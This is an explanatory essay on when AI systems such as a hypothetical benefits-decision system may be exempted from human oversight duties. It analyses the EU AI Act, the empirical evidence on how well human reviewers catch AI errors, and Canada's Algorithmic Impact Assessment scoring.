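# Risk-based exemptions from human oversight requirements for AI systems

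## What is a human oversight requirement, and what counts as an exemption?

Human oversight of an AI system means the arrangements that let people understand, supervise, correct or stop it. Legislators require it where a system's mistakes could harm someone's health, income or rights, expecting that a person will catch at least some of those mistakes. But human review adds expense and delay, and a system that very rarely causes harm may not seem to need it, so a law that imposes an oversight duty may well include exemptions. An exemption is any rule or decision that removes or reduces an oversight duty that would otherwise apply.

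The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems into tiers, legal risk categories that determine which duties apply, and requires human oversight for the high-risk tier. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) shows four tiers: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency risks, and a remainder that the Act leaves unregulated. The high-risk tier covers AI that serves as a safety component of certain regulated products (or is such a product itself), and AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, among them hiring, credit scoring and border control.

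The Act entered into force in August 2024 but applies in stages, and its rules for high-risk systems, including the oversight articles, do not yet apply. An amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for products, partly because the technical standards were late.

A hypothetical benefits agency in an EU country receives 100,000 applications a year for income support. A software system reads each application, compares it with tax and address records, and decides whether to pay. A wrong refusal can leave a family without rent money, and a wrong payment wastes public money. Under the Act, the company that built the system is the provider, and the agency using it is the deployer. Annex III lists eligibility for essential public benefits in point 5(a), so the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines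 on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat this system as high-risk by default. The Commission gives 2 August 2030 as the final compliance date for systems intended for public authorities, including those already in use before the rules began.

### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively for as long as they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, consolidated text). This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

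Paragraph 4 then lists what the people in charge of oversight must be in a position to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to spot anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
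- interrupt the system, with a stop button or something like it, so that it halts in a safe state.

A caseworker who sees only the word "refused" has little to interpret, and even one who sees the reasons cannot override the result without permission to change it. The item on automation bias is weaker than it looks, because making reviewers aware of a bias is much easier than getting them to resist it. How well reviewers perform in practice is an empirical question.

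Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so the duty varies from system to system. The provider can build the measures into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions on data protection, also ties the level of oversight to risk. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) calls for formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people is high and accepts lighter approaches where it is lower.

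Strictly speaking, a light oversight duty is not an exemption. Proportionality determines how much oversight a system needs, and an exemption reduces that amount. In practice the two can be hard to distinguish. A provider that judges its system fairly harmless can write light oversight measures into the instructions for use, and the result may look much like an exemption, though nobody had to grant one.

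Under Article 26, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. They must also monitor the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think that even correct use presents a risk of the kind the Act guards against. Otherwise they may organise their staff as they like.

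That freedom is wide, because Article 26 sets no minimum time per case. If caseworkers spend ten minutes on each of the 100,000 applications, the agency needs about ten of them full time; at one minute each, it needs one. In either case, the caseworkers can be trained and competent and have formal authority. The EDPS checklist, a voluntary self-assessment, addresses the practical problem more directly by including a maximum workload per shift and the authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.

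### In the loop, on the loop, and aggregate review

With a human in the loop, a person must act before each decision takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Under aggregate review, people examine samples of decisions and overall results instead of approving or watching each one.

People use "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes them by whether the process can produce a decision without a person's contribution. With a human in the loop, it can't. With a human on the loop, the process runs by default, and the person can redirect it. For example, a benefits agency has a human in the loop if every refusal letter waits until a caseworker clicks "send", and a human on the loop if the letters go out at midnight unless a caseworker pulls one. The staff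 and screens may be identical in both cases, but if everybody calls in sick, no refusals go out in the first case and all of them go out in the second.

Aggregate review goes by several names. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls it "over the loop". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses "systemic oversight" for something close to it, such as a designer watching a model's performance drift over many tasks and eventually retraining it. Baum and Laux reasonably class periodic review as a delayed form of on-the-loop control, but the delay matters a great deal to an applicant. If a reviewer reads a February refusal in March, the system can be fixed for April, but the family that was refused has already missed the rent. The EDPS mentions a 10% sample of decision logs as one possible rate, which for the agency would mean reviewing 10,000 files a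 year.

Oversight counts as real-time control if a person can step in before the decision takes effect. If an agency holds each day's decisions overnight and releases them only after someone has looked through the batch, Baum and Laux would count that as real-time control with a lag.

Each arrangement has a weakness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes approval of every decision as the strongest but slowest control, and as prone to rubber-stamping when volume is high. On-the-loop monitoring relies on human vigilance, which fades. Review of overall performance scales well but detects harm to individuals late.

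The first four paragraphs of Article 14 do not require a person to approve each decision, although the article is easily misread as requiring a human in the loop. Baum and Laux argue that it calls for on-the-loop capacity, meaning that the deployer has prepared and positioned people to monitor and intervene. They contrast it with Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, whose wording about decisions "based solely on automated processing" reads more naturally as a call for someone in the loop. Having someone in the loop does not guarantee oversight, since a clerk may approve every decision without examining it.

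*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) goes further and reads Article 14 as requiring only that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present. This reading is right about individual decisions but slightly too strong overall, because overseers must also be able to monitor the system, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign someone to oversee it.

The Act requires human approval before action in one case, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, except in police, border and asylum uses where the law treats this requirement as disproportionate. The requirement is an addition to the ordinary oversight measures, which suggests that those measures don't already require approval of every decision.

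An agency might argue that aggregate review alone satisfies Article 14 for low-stakes decisions that it can easily undo, since the listed abilities include reversing an output and paragraph 4 requires them only "as appropriate and proportionate". The argument looks weak for income support, because a person who first sees a decision weeks later cannot disregard it or stop it. The European Commission plans further guidelines on the high-risk requirements, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

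### Risk before and after safeguards

The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A mitigation is any measure that makes harm less likely or less severe. Inherent risk is the risk before any mitigations are counted, and residual risk is what remains once they are in place. At the benefits agency, the inherent risk is the risk the system would pose to applicants if nobody and nothing checked it. The mitigations might include a test for missing records, a quick appeal, and the caseworker.

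In its draft guidelines, the European Commission starts from a system's intended purpose when applying Annex III, and says that human involvement cannot change that purpose. A provider therefore cannot turn a high-risk system into a low-risk one by requiring a reviewer. The reviewer's role counts only as evidence of what the system's task is, for example that it does preparatory work for a human assessment. The guidelines would not be binding even in final form, but this position is sensible because providers could otherwise escape the law that requires oversight by promising oversight.

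### Five kinds of exemption

Exemptions differ in what they release and in who does the releasing.

1. *Classification outside the regulated tier.* The use stays on the list, but this particular system does too little to pose a significant risk. Under Article 6(3) of the AI Act, the agency's provider might claim this for a separate tool that only turns scanned forms into text.
2. *Assignment to a lower tier.* Here a regulator moves a whole class of systems. Article 7(3) allows the Commission to remove a use from Annex III if it no longer poses significant risks. If benefit decisions came off the list, the Article 14 duty would vanish for every benefits agency in the EU at once.
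3. *A waiver for a named system.* An official with power to revoke it grants an exemption to one system or user. Imagine that a supervisory authority lets this agency, and no other, issue decisions without caseworkers for twelve months, provided wrong refusals stay below an agreed number. Articles 6 and 7 of the AI Act offer nothing like this.
4. *Routing of low-risk cases past the reviewer.* The system keeps its tier and the reviewer keeps the job, but only some cases reach the reviewer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* favours individual approval above a certain value or for vulnerable groups, with lighter forms elsewhere. The agency could pay small awards automatically and send every refusal to a caseworker.
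5. *Recognition of another regime as equivalent.* Article 2(13) allows limits on specific high-risk requirements, Article 14 among them, for AI in products whose own safety law protects people at least as well. The Commission must specify the details by 2 August 2027. Article 26 already contains a smaller version for banks and other financial institutions, which fulfil the duty to monitor their systems by following the internal governance rules of financial services law.

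Equivalence is justified on the grounds that another set of rules already deals with the risk. Unlike the other exemptions, it does not depend on the risk being low. Routing deserves more suspicion than it first seems to. A waiver leaves a signed document and a change to Annex III takes a formal legal act, but a routing rule may be just a threshold in the agency's software. Whoever sets that threshold decides how many people get a human reviewer.

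### The circularity problem

All exemptions based on low risk face the same difficulty, because oversight is itself a way of reducing risk. Gaube and colleagues define the effectiveness of oversight as how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A low residual risk measured while a reviewer is at work therefore does not show what the risk would be without one.

A little algebra makes the problem plain. Let *e* be the share of applications that the system alone would decide wrongly, *c* the share of those errors that caseworkers catch, and *f* the share of correct decisions that caseworkers spoil. The error rate with caseworkers in place is

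*r* = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

and without them it is simply *e*. An agency that measures only *r* has one equation and three unknowns. Suppose it finds 1,000 wrong decisions among its 100,000. Any of these invented situations would fit:

| Errors by the system alone | Errors caseworkers catch | Correct decisions they spoil | Wrong decisions with caseworkers | Wrong decisions without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
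| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 500 | 250 | 750 | 1,000 | 500 |

Removing the caseworkers changes nothing in the first row, multiplies the errors by ten in the second and halves them in the third. The last case is not a trick, as Gaube and colleagues point out that human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases. (The table also treats all errors as equally bad, which they are not: a wrong refusal and a small overpayment do very different damage.)

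The number of times caseworkers override the system is a limited guide to its quality, because a low count is as consistent with a mediocre system and tired caseworkers as with an excellent system. To estimate *e*, somebody has to record the system's decisions before any caseworker changes them, then establish the right answers for a sample of cases independently of both the system and the caseworkers.

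An exemption should be based on the risk that remains when the reviewer is removed and every other safeguard stays in place. Article 14(2) comes close to this idea when it directs oversight at risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements. Inherent risk is the wrong measure because it also leaves out the other safeguards that protect applicants, such as the check for missing records and the appeal.

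Article 7 is drafted less carefully. When the Commission considers whether to remove a use from Annex III, it must weigh, among other factors, whether a human can override the system. A use could therefore seem safe enough to remove partly because people can override the system, even though removal would end the duty to ensure that they can. The Act also says that a removal must not lower the overall level of protection under EU law, but this safeguard helps only if the Commission considers what would happen if human oversight ended.

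The EDPS holds that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or to avoid harm has a deficient design and should not go into production until the design is fixed. On that view, the system in the table's second row, which caseworkers correct 9,000 times a year, is a poor candidate for exemption and perhaps should not be running at all, even though its measured error rate is the same as that of the other two.

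## How much risk does human oversight remove?

An exemption gives up whatever risk reduction human review was providing, which may be large, trivial or negative. Suppose the benefits agency measures this and finds that its system alone would get 0.5% of its 100,000 yearly decisions seriously wrong, or 500 decisions. Caseworkers catch 40% of those errors, which prevents 200, but they also wrongly overturn 0.1% of the 99,500 correct decisions, which adds about 100. Removing the caseworkers would therefore raise the number of serious errors from about 400 to 500 a year.

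With *e*, *c* and *f* as before (the system's error rate, the share of its errors that caseworkers catch, and the share of correct decisions that they spoil) and *N* for the number of decisions, the errors that caseworkers prevent on balance come to

*N* × [*ec* − (1 − *e*)*f*]

At this agency, caseworkers have to catch about 20% of the system's errors to make up for the ones they introduce. Caseworkers become less useful as the system improves. If a software update cuts the system's errors from 500 to 100, caseworkers performing as well as before will prevent 40 errors and still add about 100, so the agency would do better without them. With these figures, caseworkers add more errors than they prevent when the system's error rate is below about 0.25%.

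In the original example, caseworkers override about 300 decisions a year, but the system was right in a third of those cases. A manager who only counts overrides might assume that all 300 corrected an error. A higher override rate also does not necessarily mean better oversight. Caseworkers who reversed 5% of decisions at random would correct 25 errors and create 4,975.

If the 200 prevented errors are wrong refusals and the 100 added ones are overpayments that the agency can recover, the net figure greatly understates the caseworkers' value. If the prevented errors are overpayments and the added ones are wrong refusals, the caseworkers may be doing harm. They are also expensive, since each of the ten prevents a net total of about ten errors a year.

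### People and AI deciding together

The 40% and the 0.1% are invented figures. The broadest evidence on how real reviewers perform comes from a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which statistically pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. All the experiments reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well the two did together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is roughly the position of a caseworker in the loop.

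The results are in Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 conventionally counts as small and 0.5 as medium. On average, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 but scored 0.23 below whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The results varied with which of the two was better, and this matters a great deal for exemptions. Where people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination scored 0.54 below it, so removing the person would have improved the results in those experiments.

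One set of experiments in the pool shows both effects with the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Human involvement raised the error rate from 27% to 31% in the hotel task but cut it from 27% to 10% in the bird task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the machine. This hypothesis is plausible, and it implies that a reviewer's competence at the underlying task is a better indicator for regulators of how much risk oversight removes than the reviewer's presence.

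The AI in the experiments was wrong 27% of the time, while the benefits system is wrong in 0.5% of decisions, so we can infer little from the experiments about how many errors a caseworker would catch. But they do show that we cannot assume an AI with a human reviewer is safer than the AI alone.

Most of the AI in that pool was not generative, so the figures are partly out of date. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new to the analysis, people with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The shortfall is less certain, since only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying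 experiments. The pool also mixes accuracy with speed and creative quality, so 0.35 cannot be converted into a number of wrong decisions.

Too few researchers test the AI by itself. An experiment that compares people assisted by AI with unassisted people may help an agency decide whether to buy a system, but it does not show what would happen if the AI worked without them.

### The value of separate information

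*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at why pairing a skilled person with an accurate machine may help so little. The researchers asked 227 professional radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays of past patients. The radiologists sometimes saw only the image and sometimes also received the AI's estimated probability of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers scored the answers against the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

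The AI, an image classifier from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but giving them its estimates did not improve their assessments on average. Giving them the clinical history reduced the average distance between their assessments and the specialists' verdict by 4%.

Seeing the AI's estimates narrowed the gap between the radiologists' own probabilities and the AI's by 18%. The radiologists improved when the AI put the probability of disease near zero and got worse when it gave a middling figure, and these effects cancelled out. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the radiologists giving the AI's estimate too little weight relative to their own opinion, and treating it as independent evidence even though both opinions drew on the same X-ray. The researchers conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, a hospital should send most cases either to a radiologist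 alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

That is an argument for routing cases rather than having somebody glance at all of them. It also suggests that reviewers should bring evidence the system could not have used. A caseworker who rereads the same tax record as the system will often repeat its mistake, but a phone call to the applicant might reveal that the income on file belongs to someone else with the same name. The 2019 classifier is obsolete, and a newer one that also used the clinical history would presumably reduce the radiologists' advantage, but the habit of counting the same evidence twice seems less likely to disappear.

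### Whether reviewers stop discrimination

Legislators hope that human oversight will protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested part of that hope. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They used the results to build AI advisers for hiring and lending. The "generic" version used gender and nationality and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans, while the "fair" version used neither characteristic.

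Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some used the fair AI, some used the generic AI and some had no AI. The researchers warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these professionals followed it as readily as the others followed the fair AI. Professionals without AI tended to favour women. Those with the fair AI did not, and those with the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians.

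The professionals often disagreed with the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. They did not distinguish bad advice from good when they disagreed, which is close to the random overriding in the agency example. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Their colleagues at EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

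The study's pay scheme probably made the overseers look worse, because the researchers paid the professionals according to how well the chosen applicants performed and offered nothing for being fair. But many employers do the same. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of the professionals said that they represented their employer's perspective, and they expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for better guidance on when to override. A loan officer can have the training and authority that Article 26 requires and still not know what counts as a good reason to overrule the machine.

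### Planted errors

To measure how many errors people catch, researchers need to know where the errors are, so the simplest method is to insert them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received unaltered advice, while the other half received advice in which the researchers had inserted errors for three cases. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. About 70% of them consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

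The doctors given sound AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those given advice with planted errors, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Since the errors affected only half the cases, the loss on those cases was presumably nearer 28 points. This is discouraging for the Article 14 provision asking overseers to remain aware of automation bias, because these doctors had been taught about that sort of problem. But the trial had no group working without AI, so it does not show that the doctors would have done better alone.

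An older experiment comes closer to measuring how often people catch an AI's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

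If these figures are loosely treated as catch rates, they range from a fifth to a little under a half, which puts the agency's 40% towards the top of the range. Real caseworkers have a harder task in one respect, because the errors they need to catch are much rarer. Planted errors made up half the cases for the Pakistani doctors who received them and nearly a third of the later mammograms. A caseworker who handles 10,000 applications a year at an error rate of 0.5% sees about one serious error a week, among more than 200 sound decisions. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that the ability to oversee a system declines precisely when the system is good. If that is right, the laboratory figures overstate how well reviewers catch rare errors.

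Evidence from ordinary work points partly the other way. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, compared notes by doctors whose patients had used the chatbot with notes by doctors whose patients had not. A classifier could barely tell them apart, which the researchers took as strong evidence that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments. But a doctor can avoid copying and still miss a mistake. An agency seeking an exemption would need published figures on how often reviewers in live services catch errors, and these are hard to find.

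### Green's critique

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, objects in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such policies rest on an unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If they cannot, the policies do harm as well as failing. Green says they "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government" (quoted in Wilson, Swana and colleagues, *Humanwashing*, 2026).

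Suppose somebody objects that the benefits agency's system refuses too many eligible families, and the agency replies that a caseworker checks every refusal. That reply may end the argument without anybody finding out how many wrong refusals the caseworkers catch. If a scandal follows, the agency can blame the caseworker who sent the refusal, and the caseworker can blame the system. Wilson and colleagues call the public-relations version of this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing: an organisation mentions a human in the loop to make its system look good but never says what the human achieves.

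Under Green's remedy, an agency would have to justify both its use of the algorithm and its proposed oversight before putting the system into use. The benefits agency would need to show that automated decisions are appropriate for income support, and that caseworkers, with the screen and workload they have, catch the kind of errors that leave families unable to pay rent. A job description and a training certificate for caseworkers would not be enough.

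The critique of human oversight is sometimes overstated. In the bird experiment, people removed well over half of the AI's errors. Green's view, as reported by Wilson and colleagues, that there is no empirical evidence that adding a human brings improvement therefore no longer holds as a general statement. Wilson and colleagues also infer from the 2024 meta-analysis that improved models "may actually lead to poorer outcomes", but the losses there are relative to the AI alone. A better model can still improve the overall result, even if adding a reviewer makes that result worse than the model would achieve alone.

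These corrections don't undermine Green's main point, which is about who must produce the evidence. At present, an agency can satisfy much of an oversight duty by showing that it has appointed someone. Green proposes that the agency should have to prove beforehand that its oversight works. This would also make exemptions easier to assess, because the agency would already have most of the figures needed to judge how much risk removing the oversight would add.

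### What better reviewers can do

Defenders of oversight reply that many of these experiments tested poor oversight, and that reviewers with training, time, independent information and real authority should do better than people clicking through cases on a screen. The evidence for these conditions varies. Independent information has the best support, which comes from the clinical histories in the radiology experiment. Experience in the underlying work also helps. The very experienced mammogram readers resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast-imaging decisions, found that more advanced training had a marked protective effect, although it involved only 20 residents. General training about AI did not protect the Pakistani doctors from wrong suggestions.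 The case for more time and authority rests mostly on common sense, so a regulator should not treat their benefits as measured.

The design of the advice also matters. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, either with no AI or with GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. Those who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were correct 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. A bare diagnosis or a list of possible diagnoses brought no clear improvement. Part of the gain may have come from better advice rather than better checking, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations in the experiments up to 2023. In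 a newer comparison, which they warn is exploratory, people using generative AI improved more over unaided people when the AI gave explanations.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial of ways to reduce automation bias, using a more recent model, ChatGPT-5.1. In the trial, 72 doctors trained to use AI worked on six cases with optional advice from the model, and the researchers again planted serious errors in the advice for three cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), which suggests that simple measures can sometimes improve weak oversight.

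That result is limited as evidence for human review, because the traffic light came from three other language models that rated the advice. The agency could use such a cross-check to alert caseworkers or to hold back doubtful decisions automatically. Since the cross-check could stay in place after an exemption, the caseworkers' contribution would be only the risk they removed beyond what it removed alone.

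Human oversight has sometimes worked outside the laboratory, perhaps because the overseers had authority and were willing to use it. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions child welfare experts in the UK who corrected erroneous algorithmic advice. The article also describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even when they were told how the algorithm worked. Its recommendation that the law require tests of human oversight is sensible given these mixed results.

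A catch rate also leaves out things that reviewers do besides catching errors. A caseworker can tell a refused applicant why, listen to the answer and notice that the applicant is about to be evicted. *Better Together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, links human oversight to accountability and empathy as well as to the correction of bias. Caseworkers may also be the first to notice something new, such as a run of odd refusals after a tax office changes its forms. The calculation at the start of this section omits these benefits, which the agency would also lose if it dropped human review. But keeping them may not require a person to approve every decision. The agency could staff a telephone line for refused applicants and have an analyst look for unusual patterns, and both might work better than a caseworker with one minute per file.

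### Drop the oversight, repair it or withdraw the system

A low catch rate by itself does not settle whether to exempt a system. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the authorities would tolerate 350 serious errors a year at the agency. Take the same caseworkers throughout, catching 40% of errors and spoiling 0.1% of correct decisions, and give them three different systems:

| Serious errors by the system alone | Serious errors with these caseworkers | Sensible response |
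|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 160 | Drop the case-by-case review |
| 500 | about 400 | Repair the review or improve the system |
| 5,000 | about 3,100 | Withdraw the system |

With the best system, the caseworkers increase harm, so an exemption would reduce it. The middling system is not good enough with or without the caseworkers, but better oversight could fix that. If they caught 60% of errors and wrongly overturned half as many correct decisions as they do now, about 250 serious errors would remain. With the worst system, the same improvement would still leave more than 2,000. The caseworkers prevent the most harm there, but their presence is also used to justify running a system that should not be running, which is Green's complaint.

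Withdrawing the system also carries risk, because caseworkers must then decide the 100,000 applications without it, and in both meta-analyses people with AI outperformed people alone on average. An agency that switches off its system should therefore find out how many errors unaided caseworkers make, rather than assume that their decisions are safe. If they would make 6,000, it may be better to keep the system running with its reviewers while the provider fixes it, but the system should certainly not be exempt from oversight.

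The order of these steps matters because the agency controls its caseworkers' working conditions. It could allow them a minute per application, hide the underlying records, discourage overrides, and then present the resulting catch rate as proof that human oversight achieves nothing. A regulator who accepted this evidence would reward the agency for bad oversight. Before the regulator counts poor performance in favour of an exemption, the agency should have to show how its caseworkers perform when they have enough time to read the file, information the system did not have, and permission to disagree with the system.

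## How do regulators score the risk that remains after mitigation?

Canada's federal government uses a questionnaire to decide how much human involvement a system needs, rather than measuring how many errors reviewers catch. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using an automated decision system. The assessment adds up points for risk, deducts 15% if the safeguards score highly enough, and places the system in one of four impact levels. The level determines whether the system may make decisions by itself. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive also covers tools that only assist an officer who makes the final decision, so a department cannot avoid the assessment by promising human involvement.

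### Points, deductions and levels

The current questionnaire, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 |
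| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| Mitigation score | 41 | 77 |

The impact questions cover how the system could affect people's rights, health and finances, how long the effects would last and whether they are reversible. The data questions cover topics such as personal information and security classification. For mitigation, the department reports whom it consulted and how it protects data quality, privacy and procedural fairness. Procedural fairness includes audit trails, reasons for decisions and a way to challenge them.

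If *R* is the raw impact score and *M* the mitigation score, the current score is

- *R*, if *M* is below 80% of its maximum;
- 0.85 × *R*, if *M* is 80% of its maximum or more.

Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, a department needs 62 mitigation points to earn the deduction. The current score as a percentage of 169 then gives the level. The duties in this table follow the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a set of amendments proposed in November 2024:

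| Level | Score | Who makes the decision | Peer review | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | The system may | None | Assistant deputy minister |
| II | 26–50% | The system may | At least one expert | Assistant deputy minister |
| III | 51–75% | A person must | At least one expert | Deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | A person must | At least two experts | Treasury Board |

A deputy head is the most senior official in a department, an assistant deputy minister ranks just below, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers.

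Suppose the benefits agency were a Canadian federal department and its system scored 90 risk points. That is 53% of the maximum, which puts the system at Level III, so a caseworker would have to make the final decision on every application. If the agency also earned 62 mitigation points, the score would fall to 76.5, or 45%. The system would then be at Level II and could send out decisions by itself. The agency would have obtained an exemption by moving to a lower tier, based on its own scoring.

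The April 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* let systems at Levels I and II decide "without direct human involvement" and required a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The 2024 proposal keeps this division but describes people's roles in more detail. At Levels I and II, they take part in quality assurance, which amounts to aggregate review, and can override the system. At Levels III and IV, they review the system's decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness.

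The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The government's later guidance numbers some clauses differently from the proposal, so the adopted wording on human involvement may differ too. But the structure has survived. In its May 2026 description of the tool, the Secretariat still says that the extent of human involvement rises with the level.

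The design deals with the circularity problem because the measures that a level makes compulsory do not change the level. An agency at Level III cannot argue that its system is safe enough for Level II because caseworkers make the final decisions, since Level II would no longer require them to. Most of the points that count towards the deduction are for safeguards that would remain if caseworkers stopped making those decisions.

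### Who can cross the line

The deduction can lower a system by one level at most, and only if its raw score is near a boundary. To drop from Level III to Level II, a system must score above 50% before the deduction and 50% or less after it. Since 50 divided by 0.85 is 58.8, only raw scores of roughly 51% to 59%, or about 86 to 99 points, qualify. (A score of 100 points would fall to 50.3%, so its level depends on rounding.) By the same calculation, systems with raw scores of about 26% to 29% drop from Level II to Level I, and those with about 76% to 88% drop from Level IV to Level III.

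Within the window, the single threshold produces some odd results:

| Raw score | Mitigation score | Current score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 | 61 | 86 (51%) | III |
| 99 | 62 | 84.15 (50%) | II |
| 110 | 77 | 93.5 (55%) | III |

The system with 99 risk points is exempt from the requirement for a human decision, while a less risky one with 86 points is not, because its department is one mitigation point short. The third department has every safeguard on the list, but this doesn't change its level. The scoring gives a department with 61 mitigation points a strong incentive to earn one more, but no incentive to go beyond 62. A sliding deduction would remove this jump, although there would still be cutoffs between the four levels.

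The deduction also isn't tied to any particular risk. If the main risk at the benefits agency is that the system confuses two applicants with the same name, good privacy protection earns mitigation points but does nothing to prevent this. The agency could even skip consultation, since the other measures offer 67 points and it needs only 62. Some of the credit also goes to things that departments have to do anyway. For example, the directive requires every department to give people a way to challenge decisions, and the mitigation questions also cover the recourse process.

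Adding the risk points together causes a similar problem. A system with the maximum score for both decision and impact would have 60 points, or 36% of the total, and would still need about 26 points from other areas to reach Level III. A system that dangerous would probably score those points, but a grave and irreversible effect on people does not by itself guarantee that a human makes the decision. The data section can contribute 55 points, slightly more than the impact section.

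### Departments scoring themselves

Under the instructions, a department that does not know the answer to a question should select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it is unsure it has, but not for risk questions, where ignorance lowers the risk score. If six of the agency's 90 points came from questions it could truthfully say it was unable to answer, saying so would reduce its score to 84, just under 50%. The system would then be at Level II without any mitigation points.

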